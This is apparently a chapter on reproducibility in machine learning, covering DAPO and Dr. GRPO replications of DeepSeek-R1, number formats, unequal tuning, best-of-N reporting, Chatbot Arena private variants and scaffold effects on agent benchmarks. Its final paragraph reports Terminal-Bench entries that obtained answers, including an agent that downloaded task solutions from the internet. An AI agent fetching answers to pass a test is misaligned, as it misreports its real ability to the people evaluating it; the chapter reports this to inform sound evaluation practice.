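After DeepSeek-R1 came out, many groups tried and failed to match its results. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complained in *DAPO* that "key technical details of state-of-the-art reasoning LLMs are concealed", citing OpenAI's o1 blog post and DeepSeek's R1 report. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that DeepSeek had also trained with its R1 method, and tested on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. DeepSeek's version scored 47%, and their first attempt scored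 30%. This 17-point shortfall combines the shift D, the gap caused by a replicator's departures from the original procedure, with some random variation.

For that first attempt, they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek had published in 2024. GRPO is a cheaper relative of PPO. It does without the value network, and estimates how good a response is by comparing it with other responses to the same question. If a model writes G responses and response i earns reward R_i, its advantage is

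Â_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where mean(R) and std(R) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one response out of four is correct, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO then maximizes

Ê[(1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t (min(r_i,t · Â_i, clip(r_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_i) − β · KL(π_θ, π_ref))]

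The inner part is PPO's clipped formula, applied to each token. Here r_i,t is the ratio of the new to the old probability of token t in response i, and |o_i| is the number of tokens in that response. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from a reference model π_ref. DAPO leaves this term out because a model learning to reason at length has to change a lot from its initial state.

Yu and colleagues added five changes, one at a time:

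| Recipe | AIME 2024 score (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + higher upper clip | 38 | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | +8 |
| DeepSeek's own run | 47 | |

Overlong filtering leaves responses that hit the length limit out of the loss. The program cuts these responses off and marks them wrong even if the reasoning was sound up to that point, so training on them could penalize the model for good reasoning.

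Raising the upper clip limit helps the model keep exploring. With the usual ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before the formula stops pushing it up. A token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the clip does not limit it. Likely tokens therefore gain probability more easily than unlikely ones, and the model's responses become nearly identical. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 but kept the lower one at 0.2, because raising it too would push some tokens' probabilities down to zero.

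Soft overlong punishment penalizes very long responses. The penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens, then grows linearly to −1 at the 20,480-token limit. A response of 18,432 tokens gets a penalty of −0.5.

Token-level loss changes GRPO's formula to average once over all the tokens in a group, instead of first over the tokens in each response and then over the responses. GRPO's method gives every response the same total weight, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a hundredth as much as a token in a 100-token response. As a result, long responses that turn into gibberish are penalized too little per token, and the model learns too little from good long responses.

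Finally, dynamic sampling skips questions whose responses are all right or all wrong. In these groups every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Such questions become more common as the model improves. DAPO keeps drawing questions until the batch is full of ones with mixed results.

The table is good evidence that the whole package works, but weaker evidence about each part. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and three of the five changes gained less than that. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at the test, which reduces random variation from answering but not from training, and the table doesn't include the spread across training seeds. The measured gains also depend on the order in which the changes were added, as they did with PPO's formula and its code-level details. Dynamic sampling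 might have gained more or less than 8 points if it had been added first.

DAPO does not show what DeepSeek did, because Yu and colleagues closed the 17-point gap with their own tricks and data, and DeepSeek may have reached 47% by a different route. Yu and colleagues suspect that the R1 report left out critical details, and the gap fits that suspicion. They released their code, their settings and a set of 17,000 problems. They also describe how they rewrote the problems so that a simple program could check the answers. For example, they changed a question whose answer was 11 − 2√6 to ask for the sum of 11, 2 and 6.

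### A flaw in the formula, and in the code for a different formula

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticized the same 1/|o_i| term for a different reason in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dated four days after DAPO. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token of the first gets a push of −0.01 and each token of the second only −0.001. The term therefore weakens the per-token penalty on long wrong answers, and it favors short correct ones.

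DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that part of the growth can come from the training formula. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) separately reports the same length bias. It also found that a related method produced longer outputs when it trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when it trained on correct ones alone.

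Liu, Chen and colleagues then checked five open-source PPO programs used for language models. PPO's formula has no 1/|o_i| term, so it should not have the length bias, but all five programs divided by the response length. The researchers suspect that programmers carried this step over from pretraining, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless. Two of the programs came from teams that had described growing responses as a skill emerging from reinforcement learning. Anyone who read only PPO's formula would have ruled out length bias as a cause of that growth.

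The second problem is the division by std(R), the standard deviation of the rewards. When a question is very easy or very hard, nearly all the responses get the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it gives the question more weight. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". In their test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it kept responses from growing excessively long and made incorrect ones much shorter, with about the same accuracy.

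The second division is less clearly a mistake. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats it as a fault because the questions that the model gets right half the time carry the most information. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 artificial questions and found that 17.0% of GRPO's total push went to the very easy and very hard ones, against 14.3% for Dr. GRPO. The difference is modest, and the extra push was useful, as GRPO raised the hardest quarter of the questions to a 99% success rate over the run. However, each artificial question was a single adjustable number, whereas a real model shares its weights across all questions.

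The prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question, can matter even more than the formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested two base models from the Qwen2.5-Math family on five sets of mathematics problems, and these are the average scores before any reinforcement learning:

| Prompt | 1.5B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
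| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |

With suitable training questions, reinforcement learning brought the 1.5B model to about 40% whichever template it used. A team that started from the R1 template could accurately report a gain of 32 points, while a team that used no template would see a gain of 7. But most of the first team's gain would come from undoing damage the template caused. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions followed by their answers in the pretraining text, which would explain why these "base" models answer questions so readily. If so, an undisclosed choice in pretraining affects every replication of R1-Zero that starts from these models.

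### Which tricks matter depends on who tests them

By mid-2025, a reader of this literature had conflicting instructions. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and Dr. GRPO does not. GRPO averages over responses and DAPO averages over tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, most of them at Alibaba, tested such choices one at a time in a single program. They used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family, each as a base model and as a version that its developers had already fine-tuned, and trained them on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems. Their results differ from DAPO's in several places:

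| Trick | Yu and colleagues (32B base model) | Liu, Liu and colleagues (4B and 8B models) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher upper clip | +2 points | Helped fine-tuned models; did little for base models or hurt them |
| Overlong filtering | +6 points, with a limit of 20,480 tokens | Clear benefit with a limit of 8,000 tokens, much smaller with 20,000 |
| Token-level loss | +1 point and steadier training | Helped base models; fine-tuned ones mostly did better with GRPO's averaging |
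| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Kept it | Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation worked better |
| Dynamic sampling | +8 points | Not tested separately |

The first two rows conflict most with DAPO's results. Yu and colleagues got their gains with a base model and a high limit on response length, conditions where Liu, Liu and colleagues found little benefit. Differences in model size, data or the order in which the tricks were added could explain this. In the Alibaba experiments, the best upper clip varied with model size. The 4B model did best with 0.32, the highest value they tried, and the 8B model did best with 0.28. Most papers copy 0.28 from DAPO.

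Liu, Liu and colleagues found that removing the division by the standard deviation helped on easy problems, where most responses in a batch get the same reward and the division makes the updates very large. Removing it made little difference on hard problems. They then made only two changes to PPO's formula without a value network and called the result Lite PPO. The first change subtracts the group's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation, and the second averages the loss over tokens. Lite PPO beat GRPO and DAPO on the base models.

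This does not settle how well DAPO works, because its designers tuned it for a much larger model. The configuration that Liu, Liu and colleagues list also fixes a single seed, and the shaded bands around their learning curves show variation within a training run, not between seeds. They caution that their conclusions may not carry over to other model families, and ask companies to disclose more, since outsiders cannot study how a model's undisclosed training history affects these results.

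The effect of a trick on training time can also vary between projects. Yu and colleagues found that dynamic sampling hardly changed the total training time, since the model needed fewer steps. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to rate image quality, reported that 15.75% of its GRPO groups produced no learning signal. DAPO's dynamic sampling fixed this and improved the scores slightly, but it needed 1.866 times as many responses and made each pass through the data about 40% slower, so the researchers went back to GRPO.

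Luck could account for some of the disagreement. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared variants of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model, using five seeds each on a 1.5B model. One variant, ORPO, beat plain DPO by 4.12 points on grade-school mathematics, with p = 0.0134. This missed the study's threshold of p < 0.0026, which was strict because the study tested so many variants. DPO is a different kind of training from GRPO and DAPO, but the gains from four of the five steps in DAPO's table are smaller than ORPO's or not much larger.

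### Rounding errors that looked like bad algorithms

One possible hidden cause is the number format used in training. Most developers train language models in BF16, a 16-bit format that uses 8 bits for range and 7 for precision. The older FP16 format uses 5 for range and 10 for precision. The smallest number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.00098 for FP16. BF16 became the standard because its wide range keeps very small values from turning into zero during pretraining. Papers treat the choice as routine, and Huang and colleagues mention it once, in a list of their software.

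Reinforcement learning for language models normally uses two programs, a fast one that generates the responses and another that computes the updates. Both run the same weights, but they do the arithmetic and rounding differently. The small errors add up over thousands of tokens, so the second program calculates different probabilities for the responses than the first did. In effect, it trains the model on responses from a slightly different model.

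In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it had solved in between 20% and 80% of 40 attempts. Because the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound algorithm should bring it close to 100%. In BF16, GRPO (with Dr. GRPO's corrections) peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. The only BF16 method that stayed stable reweights each response to correct for the mismatch between training and inference, but it learned slowly and reached at most 95%. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%. It also scored 39% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 34% for the best BF16 method.

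The algorithms also performed almost identically in FP16. If that holds more widely, then some of the published differences between algorithms came from how well each one tolerated rounding errors. As with PPO, a formula would have received credit for the effect of a setting that few people thought worth discussing. Qi and colleagues also found and fixed a bug in a popular library's version of Dr. GRPO, so some comparisons that used that version may have been unfair to Dr. GRPO.

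Others have confirmed part of this. *Relax* (2026) reports that FP16 cut the average difference between the two programs' log-probabilities from 0.0122 to 0.0016 on a 4B model. Rewards turned positive after about 15 steps instead of 30, but both formats reached nearly the same final reward. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined FP16 with a fix for another rounding problem and found that DAPO's responses became more varied during training, whereas before they had become nearly identical. DAPO's higher upper clip is meant to preserve variety, so its apparent benefit may also depend on the number format.

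*Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a different fix. In its experiments, FP16 runs collapsed much as BF16 runs did, and a learning-rate schedule triggered by response length stabilized them. The paper concludes that the mismatch is mainly an optimization problem.

Researchers also disagree about why FP16 helps. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) made the two programs match numerically and still found that BF16 learned more slowly. The proposed reason is that weights get stuck when updates are too small to reach the next value the format can represent. A weight near 0.001 has neighbors about 0.0000076 away in BF16 and about 0.00000095 away in FP16, so a step of 0.000001, the learning rate Yu and colleagues used, reaches the next value only in FP16. Stochastic rounding, which randomly rounds such a step up or down, let BF16 match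 FP16's rewards on models of 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters. Even without it, BF16 usually caught up on test scores later in training.

FP16 seems to speed up early learning fairly reliably. Whether it prevents collapse appears to depend on the setup, and it probably affects the final score of a long, stable run less than Qi and colleagues' results suggest. A researcher who stops a replication early, or whose run collapses, could easily blame the algorithm for a difference that the number format caused.

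### What companies report and what open projects record

Few company reports give readers enough detail to check which training methods were used. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* examined the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to models released in June 2026. No report named more than a few of the reinforcement-learning methods that are common in public training code, and four, including DeepSeek-R1's, named none. Token-level loss was named most often, in 3 of the 13 reports. When a report doesn't mention a method, the company may have tried and rejected it, used it without saying so, or never considered it.

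Smaller releases also leave out details. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) collected the recipes of published reasoning models from their papers, model cards, blog posts and training scripts. For Nvidia's ProRL v2, it found the algorithm, the number of steps (3,000), the number of training problems (136,000) and the length limit, but not the sampling temperature during training, which controls how varied the model's responses are. It did find the temperature (0.7) for Open-RS3, which derives from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

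A few projects publish far more of their training recipes. The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo 3 models in 2025 with the training data, code and checkpoints from every stage, so an outsider can rerun one stage without rebuilding the earlier ones. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how a team trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, including which design changes the team tested and rejected and how it tracked down faults in the main run. In Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, researchers announce experiments in a public forum before running them, and the record stays there even if an experiment fails. Marin's account of its first 8-billion-parameter model describes how the team changed the data mixture and learning rate partway through training.

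## Hidden choices in tuning, selection and evaluation

PPO's reward scaling and DAPO's higher clip limit affect how a model trains, but a team can also raise its published score without changing its method. For example, it can tune its own method more than the baseline, or run an experiment ten times and publish the best run. A description of the algorithm doesn't reveal these choices. The released code often doesn't either, because it usually contains the final settings but not the search that led to them.

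### Tuning the new method harder than the baseline

In the invented bird example, the team tried 200 settings for its own method and ran the baseline with its default setting. Suppose each method's settings score 80% on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the default is an average setting. The best of 200 settings then scores about 82.7%, by a formula derived below, so the new method appears to win by 2.7 points. The tuned model may really name more birds correctly, but the baseline would have gained as much from the same search.

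Researchers in several fields have found this pattern by retuning older methods. In 2018 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom retuned the LSTM, a network design from the 1990s, for language modeling, and it beat newer designs that had been presented as improvements. On one dataset the LSTM got 1,500 rounds of Bayesian optimization, a search that uses earlier results to choose each new setting. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) use this case in *Show Your Work* to explain when a comparison is safe. A win with the smaller tuning budget stands, because more tuning could only help the winner, but a win with the larger budget may be due to the extra tuning.

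In 2020, Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim compared methods for metric learning, which trains a network to place images of similar things close together. Papers in that field had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. When they tested the methods under equal conditions, they found that the improvements over time were marginal at best.

The best-known case concerns recommender systems, which suggest products or films. Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and two colleagues examined 18 papers from 2015 to 2018 that used neural networks to recommend items. *A Practical Guide to Reproducible ML Research* (Hager, 2025) reports that they could reproduce only 7 of the 18, and that simple heuristics, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, beat 6 of those 7. The seventh method beat the heuristics but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. All seven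 papers had reported progress, so their baselines must have been weaker than they needed to be.

A later survey suggests that the habit continued. Faisal Shehzad and Dietmar Jannach looked at 21 recommender papers from 2022 and found, according to Hager's summary, that six contained no information about hyperparameters and four copied their settings from earlier work. Only two reported the search ranges, search method and final values, with separate tuning for each dataset. When Shehzad and Jannach tuned the methods themselves, the worst tuned method beat every untuned one on a standard dataset of film ratings. An author in that field could therefore make almost any method look best by tuning it and leaving the others untuned.

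To judge a comparison between a new method and a baseline, a reader needs to know the range of settings searched for each, the number of trials and how the best settings were chosen. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing. They found that 74% of the papers reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and only 8% the search ranges.

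Equal tuning budgets do not guarantee a fair comparison. Dodge and colleagues note that researchers already know good ranges for popular models, so 50 trials are more effective on a familiar method than on a new one. Unequal tuning can therefore favor the baseline too, although authors have no reason to undertune their own method.

### The best of ten runs

Tuning means choosing the best of many settings. A team can also choose the best of many runs with the same settings, which raises the reported score without improving the method.

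Suppose each run scores μ + σZ. Here μ is the method's average score, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(z) be the probability that one draw is at most z. The best of N draws is at most z only if all N of them are, and the runs are independent, so

P(best of N ≤ z) = Φ(z)^N

Differentiating gives the density of the best draw, N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1), where φ is the bell curve itself. The expected value of the best draw is then

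E_N = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

and the expected score of the best run is μ + σ · E_N. For two runs, the integral has a simple answer. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of two draws is 0 in expectation, and the expected distance is 2/√π, so E_2 = 1/√π, or about 0.56. For most larger N, a computer has to evaluate the integral.

| Runs (N) | E_N | Points added if σ = 0.5 | Chance of beating one run of an identical method |
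|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 99% |

If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, reporting the best of ten runs adds about 0.77 points on average with no real improvement. If a team runs its method ten times and an identical baseline once, each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest, so the method beats the baseline 10 times out of 11 on average. This win rate does not depend on the scores being normally distributed. The gain in score grows slowly after the first few runs, so a team does not need much computing to get most of it.

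Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected data that can test the formula. They worked with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an AI agent must fix a reported fault in real software and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it asks for and decides when to stop. They ran each agent ten times on the whole benchmark. For four of the agents, the expected best run, calculated from the mean and the standard deviation, compares with the actual best as follows:

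| Model, scaffold and temperature | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Expected best of ten (%) | Actual best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym, 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 26.1 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym, 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent, 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 32.9 | 32.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent, 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 21.9 | 21.4 |

The formula comes within half a point each time. Two of the rows used temperature 0, at which a model should always choose its most likely next token and so give the same answer. The scores still varied, because rounding and the order in which the hardware processes requests differ between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise, since most papers run each task once.

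Publishing the best run is acceptable if researchers disclose that they selected it. Dodge and colleagues praise a team that reported the best of 20 or 100 random initializations of the language model BERT, because the team also published the distribution of results from all the runs.

### Reporting a curve instead of a maximum

Dodge and colleagues proposed a remedy for both unequal tuning and best-of-N selection. Authors publish the score a researcher should expect after 1 trial, 2 trials, and so on up to the number they ran, instead of a single best score. This requires no extra experiments because every tuning trial has already produced a validation score.

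The calculation uses the same rule as above, with the observed scores in place of the bell curve. Suppose the bird team tried five random settings, which scored 78, 80, 81, 82 and 84% on the validation set. After one trial, the expected score is the plain average, 81.0%. For two trials, the best is at most 82 only if both are, which happens with probability (4/5)² = 16/25, and at most 81 with probability (3/5)² = 9/25. The chance that the best is exactly 82 is therefore 7/25. Working out the other four chances in the same way gives an expected best of

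(1 · 78 + 3 · 80 + 5 · 81 + 7 · 82 + 9 · 84) / 25 = 82.1%

Which of two methods scores higher often depends on how many hyperparameter settings are tried. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for a simple logistic regression classifier and a neural network, on a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression was ahead with fewer than 10 trials, and the network was ahead with more. A reader given only the final scores would have concluded that the network was better.

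Researchers can also use the curves to estimate how much tuning went into an old result. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, Dodge and colleagues needed 55 random-search trials, or about 18 days on one GPU, before the expected score matched the published one. The BiDAF paper reported no such search. BiDAF's designers may have needed far fewer trials, because a skilled researcher tuning by hand starts with better guesses than a random search.

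Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and tends to come out too low. In the bird example, the formula gives 82.1% because it includes pairs in which the same setting appears twice, while averaging the best score over the ten pairs of different settings gives 82.4%. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased replacement. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, apparently because their results varied less. The original estimate and the unbiased one are both much more informative than a single maximum.

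### Choosing by test score and averaging at test time

Some choices made late in training or after it raise the score. One is to pick the checkpoint that does best on the test set. Because the same data is used to choose the checkpoint and to evaluate it, the score is partly due to luck.

This adds more to the score when the checkpoints make different mistakes. Suppose the bird team has ten equally good checkpoints, and for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 6% of the 2,000 test photographs. The difference between two checkpoints' scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.06/2,000), or 0.55 points. That corresponds to independent noise of about 0.39 points in each checkpoint's score, so the highest-scoring of the ten will look about 0.6 points better than it is. A smaller test set inflates the score more, by about 1.9 points with 200 photographs.

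Musgrave and his co-authors found that metric-learning papers commonly had no validation set and reported the best test accuracy seen during training. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a similar problem in unsupervised domain adaptation, which is meant to teach a model to handle a new kind of data without labels for it. Researchers often use those labels anyway to decide when to stop training. They also mention models that train on the test images with the labels removed. Papers may not disclose these practices, and a replicator who uses a proper validation set will get a lower score.

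Test-time augmentation and ensembling improve the predictions themselves. Test-time augmentation, like the bird team's ten crops, combines one model's predictions on several altered copies of an input, while ensembling combines the predictions of several separately trained models. If three bird classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right 0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they all fail on the same photographs, a majority vote is still right only 80% of the time. Real models fall somewhere in between. Test-time augmentation usually helps less than ensembling because one model tends to repeat its mistakes across the altered copies.

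Both techniques also multiply the computing needed for each prediction, by ten for ten crops. Hicsonmez and colleagues have seen a case that is particularly hard to catch in semantic segmentation, the task of labeling every pixel of an image. Researchers use the undisclosed extras to get a record score on a benchmark whose answers are hidden on a server, then demonstrate the basic method on a second dataset with public answers, where everything reproduces. Hicsonmez and colleagues speak from experience and give no figures for how common this is or how many points it adds. A reader would need to know how many copies or models the researchers averaged, and whether the baseline got the same treatment.

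### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Companies that release language models can pick the best of N on a larger scale. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 100 points wins about 64%.

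Meta's Llama 4 drew attention to the selection problem in April 2025. The version that ranked high on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. The leaderboard's operator said Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that this was part of a wider practice. Some companies tested many variants of a model on the site under anonymous labels and published a score only for the one they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested from January to March 2025, in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including the site's separate ranking for images. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

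In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company that tested 20 variants and kept the best gained about 50 points. A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which conflicts with the simulation as the text describes it. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

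LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any company may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. An accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on the variance the researchers chose.

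The two sides assume different spreads in score between variants. Under the best-of-N formula, the operator's gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, while Singh and colleagues' gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27. The operator simulated identical models, whose scores differ only because the number of votes is limited, whereas Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differ in quality. Real variants do differ in quality, so 11 points probably underestimates what a company gains by testing many of them. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two larger variants suggests a wide spread, but this is only one pair, and their margins of error overlap.

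The operator also argues that if variants differ in quality, a benchmark should help a company find its best one. This is a fair defense of the published score as a description of the published model, but a weaker defense of the ranking, because a company that tested 27 variants is ranked against one that submitted a single model, much as the tuned method was compared with the untuned baseline. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the operator's first public reply did not address this point. He argued that quietly withdrawing the other scores hides how well a company usually does.

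Private testing also gives companies data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operator replied that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

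The rules have since become stricter. As of April 30, 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants. If a company releases one of them, the site marks that variant's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A company that wants a score before release has to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The site still reports the results for unreleased variants only to the company, so a visitor can't tell whether a top score is the best of 2 variants or of 40.

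### Question formats, repeated attempts and votes

A language model's score also depends on how the evaluator asks the question and how many tries the model gets. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared test scores with and without a list of possible answers for each question. Removing the list raised the safety score by 4.8 points on a social bias test and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 9.2 points.

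These differences reflect both the question format and the scoring method, since a program extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open answers. They do not mean that the models became safer. This is still a problem for readers, because a company could report either number as its model's safety.

Gringras's main experiment, with six models and 60,112 scored responses, shows how a scaffold can unintentionally change a test's format. In a "map-reduce" scaffold, one model call splits the task, several others work on the pieces, and a last call combines the results. Most of the working calls never received the answer options. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points on average, though on the sycophancy test Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. The other two scaffolds changed the average by less than one point. Gringras used Opus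 4.6, one of the models under test, to build most of the evaluation software, and calls for an independent team to repeat the work.

Repeated attempts can move a score much further. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on a first attempt. With five attempts, the score is 52.9% if one success is enough and 15.5% if all five have to succeed. An agent with the same 34.4% chance on every task would reach 1 − 0.656⁵ = 88% in five attempts, but the real gain is smaller because an agent fails on some tasks every time. All three scores are legitimate measurements, but a paper that compares its own best-of-five score with a rival's first-attempt score can show a lead of 18.5 points even if the two agents are identical.

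Counting a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds assumes that somebody can recognize the right answer. Voting avoids this assumption by having the model answer the question several times and submitting the most common answer. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 60% of the time, a vote of five is right 68% of the time, but if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right only 32% of the time. When wrong answers are scattered over many possibilities, as in mathematics, voting can help even when the model is usually wrong. Users could do the same with five times the computation, so a company can honestly report the score if it also reports the procedure.

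OpenAI reported the evaluation settings for its o3 model only vaguely. In December 2024 it announced that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Gülen (2025) reported that the public version scored about 10% the following April in a test by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark. OpenAI had said that the higher number came from "aggressive test-time compute settings" and had also published a lower score that matched Epoch's, so it had not hidden the difference completely. But outsiders could not learn what the settings were or how much of the 25% came from the model itself. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, listed extreme amounts of computing, tools, scaffolding and majority voting as possible explanations. Epoch found a similar gap with the smaller o3-mini and commented, "We lack full insight into their methods" (quoted in *Don't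 over-update on FrontierMath results*).

### The software and hardware around the model

The scaffold has become the most important hidden choice for agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected scores of the same model in different scaffolds ("harness" is another word for scaffold). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% in a public scaffold and 72–75% in the company's own. If a company published its model's score in its own scaffold beside a rival's score in a public one, it would repeat the untuned-baseline problem of the recommender papers that tuned one method and not the others.

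Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. Their evidence comes largely from public leaderboards and company reports, where other conditions may differ too. In a controlled comparison, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than noise. Tokens used per solved task, however, differed by a factor of up to 40. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) partly reconciles these results. The scaffold's effect varies across benchmarks, and a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves while barely changing the total. The largest gaps that Zhang and colleagues list probably arise when one scaffold suits the model or the task much better than the other.

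The memory and processing power available during a test also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) examines this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands on a computer. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount reduced crashes, but any change in the success rate was within the noise. Above that, agents began to solve tasks they had failed before, because they could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

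On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, giving agents five times as much memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic rigorously tested only its own models, but it advises skepticism about any lead under 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has new time, memory and processor limits, set using Anthropic's method.

Some setups go beyond generous conditions and give the agent the answers. The Terminal-Bench team named several such entries on its leaderboard. OB-1's developers had lengthened the time limits and said they did not know this was against the rules. The Terminal-Bench team later found encrypted solutions stored inside the agent's program. Another agent, Pilot, received each task's test folder during setup, which its company called an accident. ForgeCode began each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several cases it downloaded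 the solution from the internet and put it in that file.

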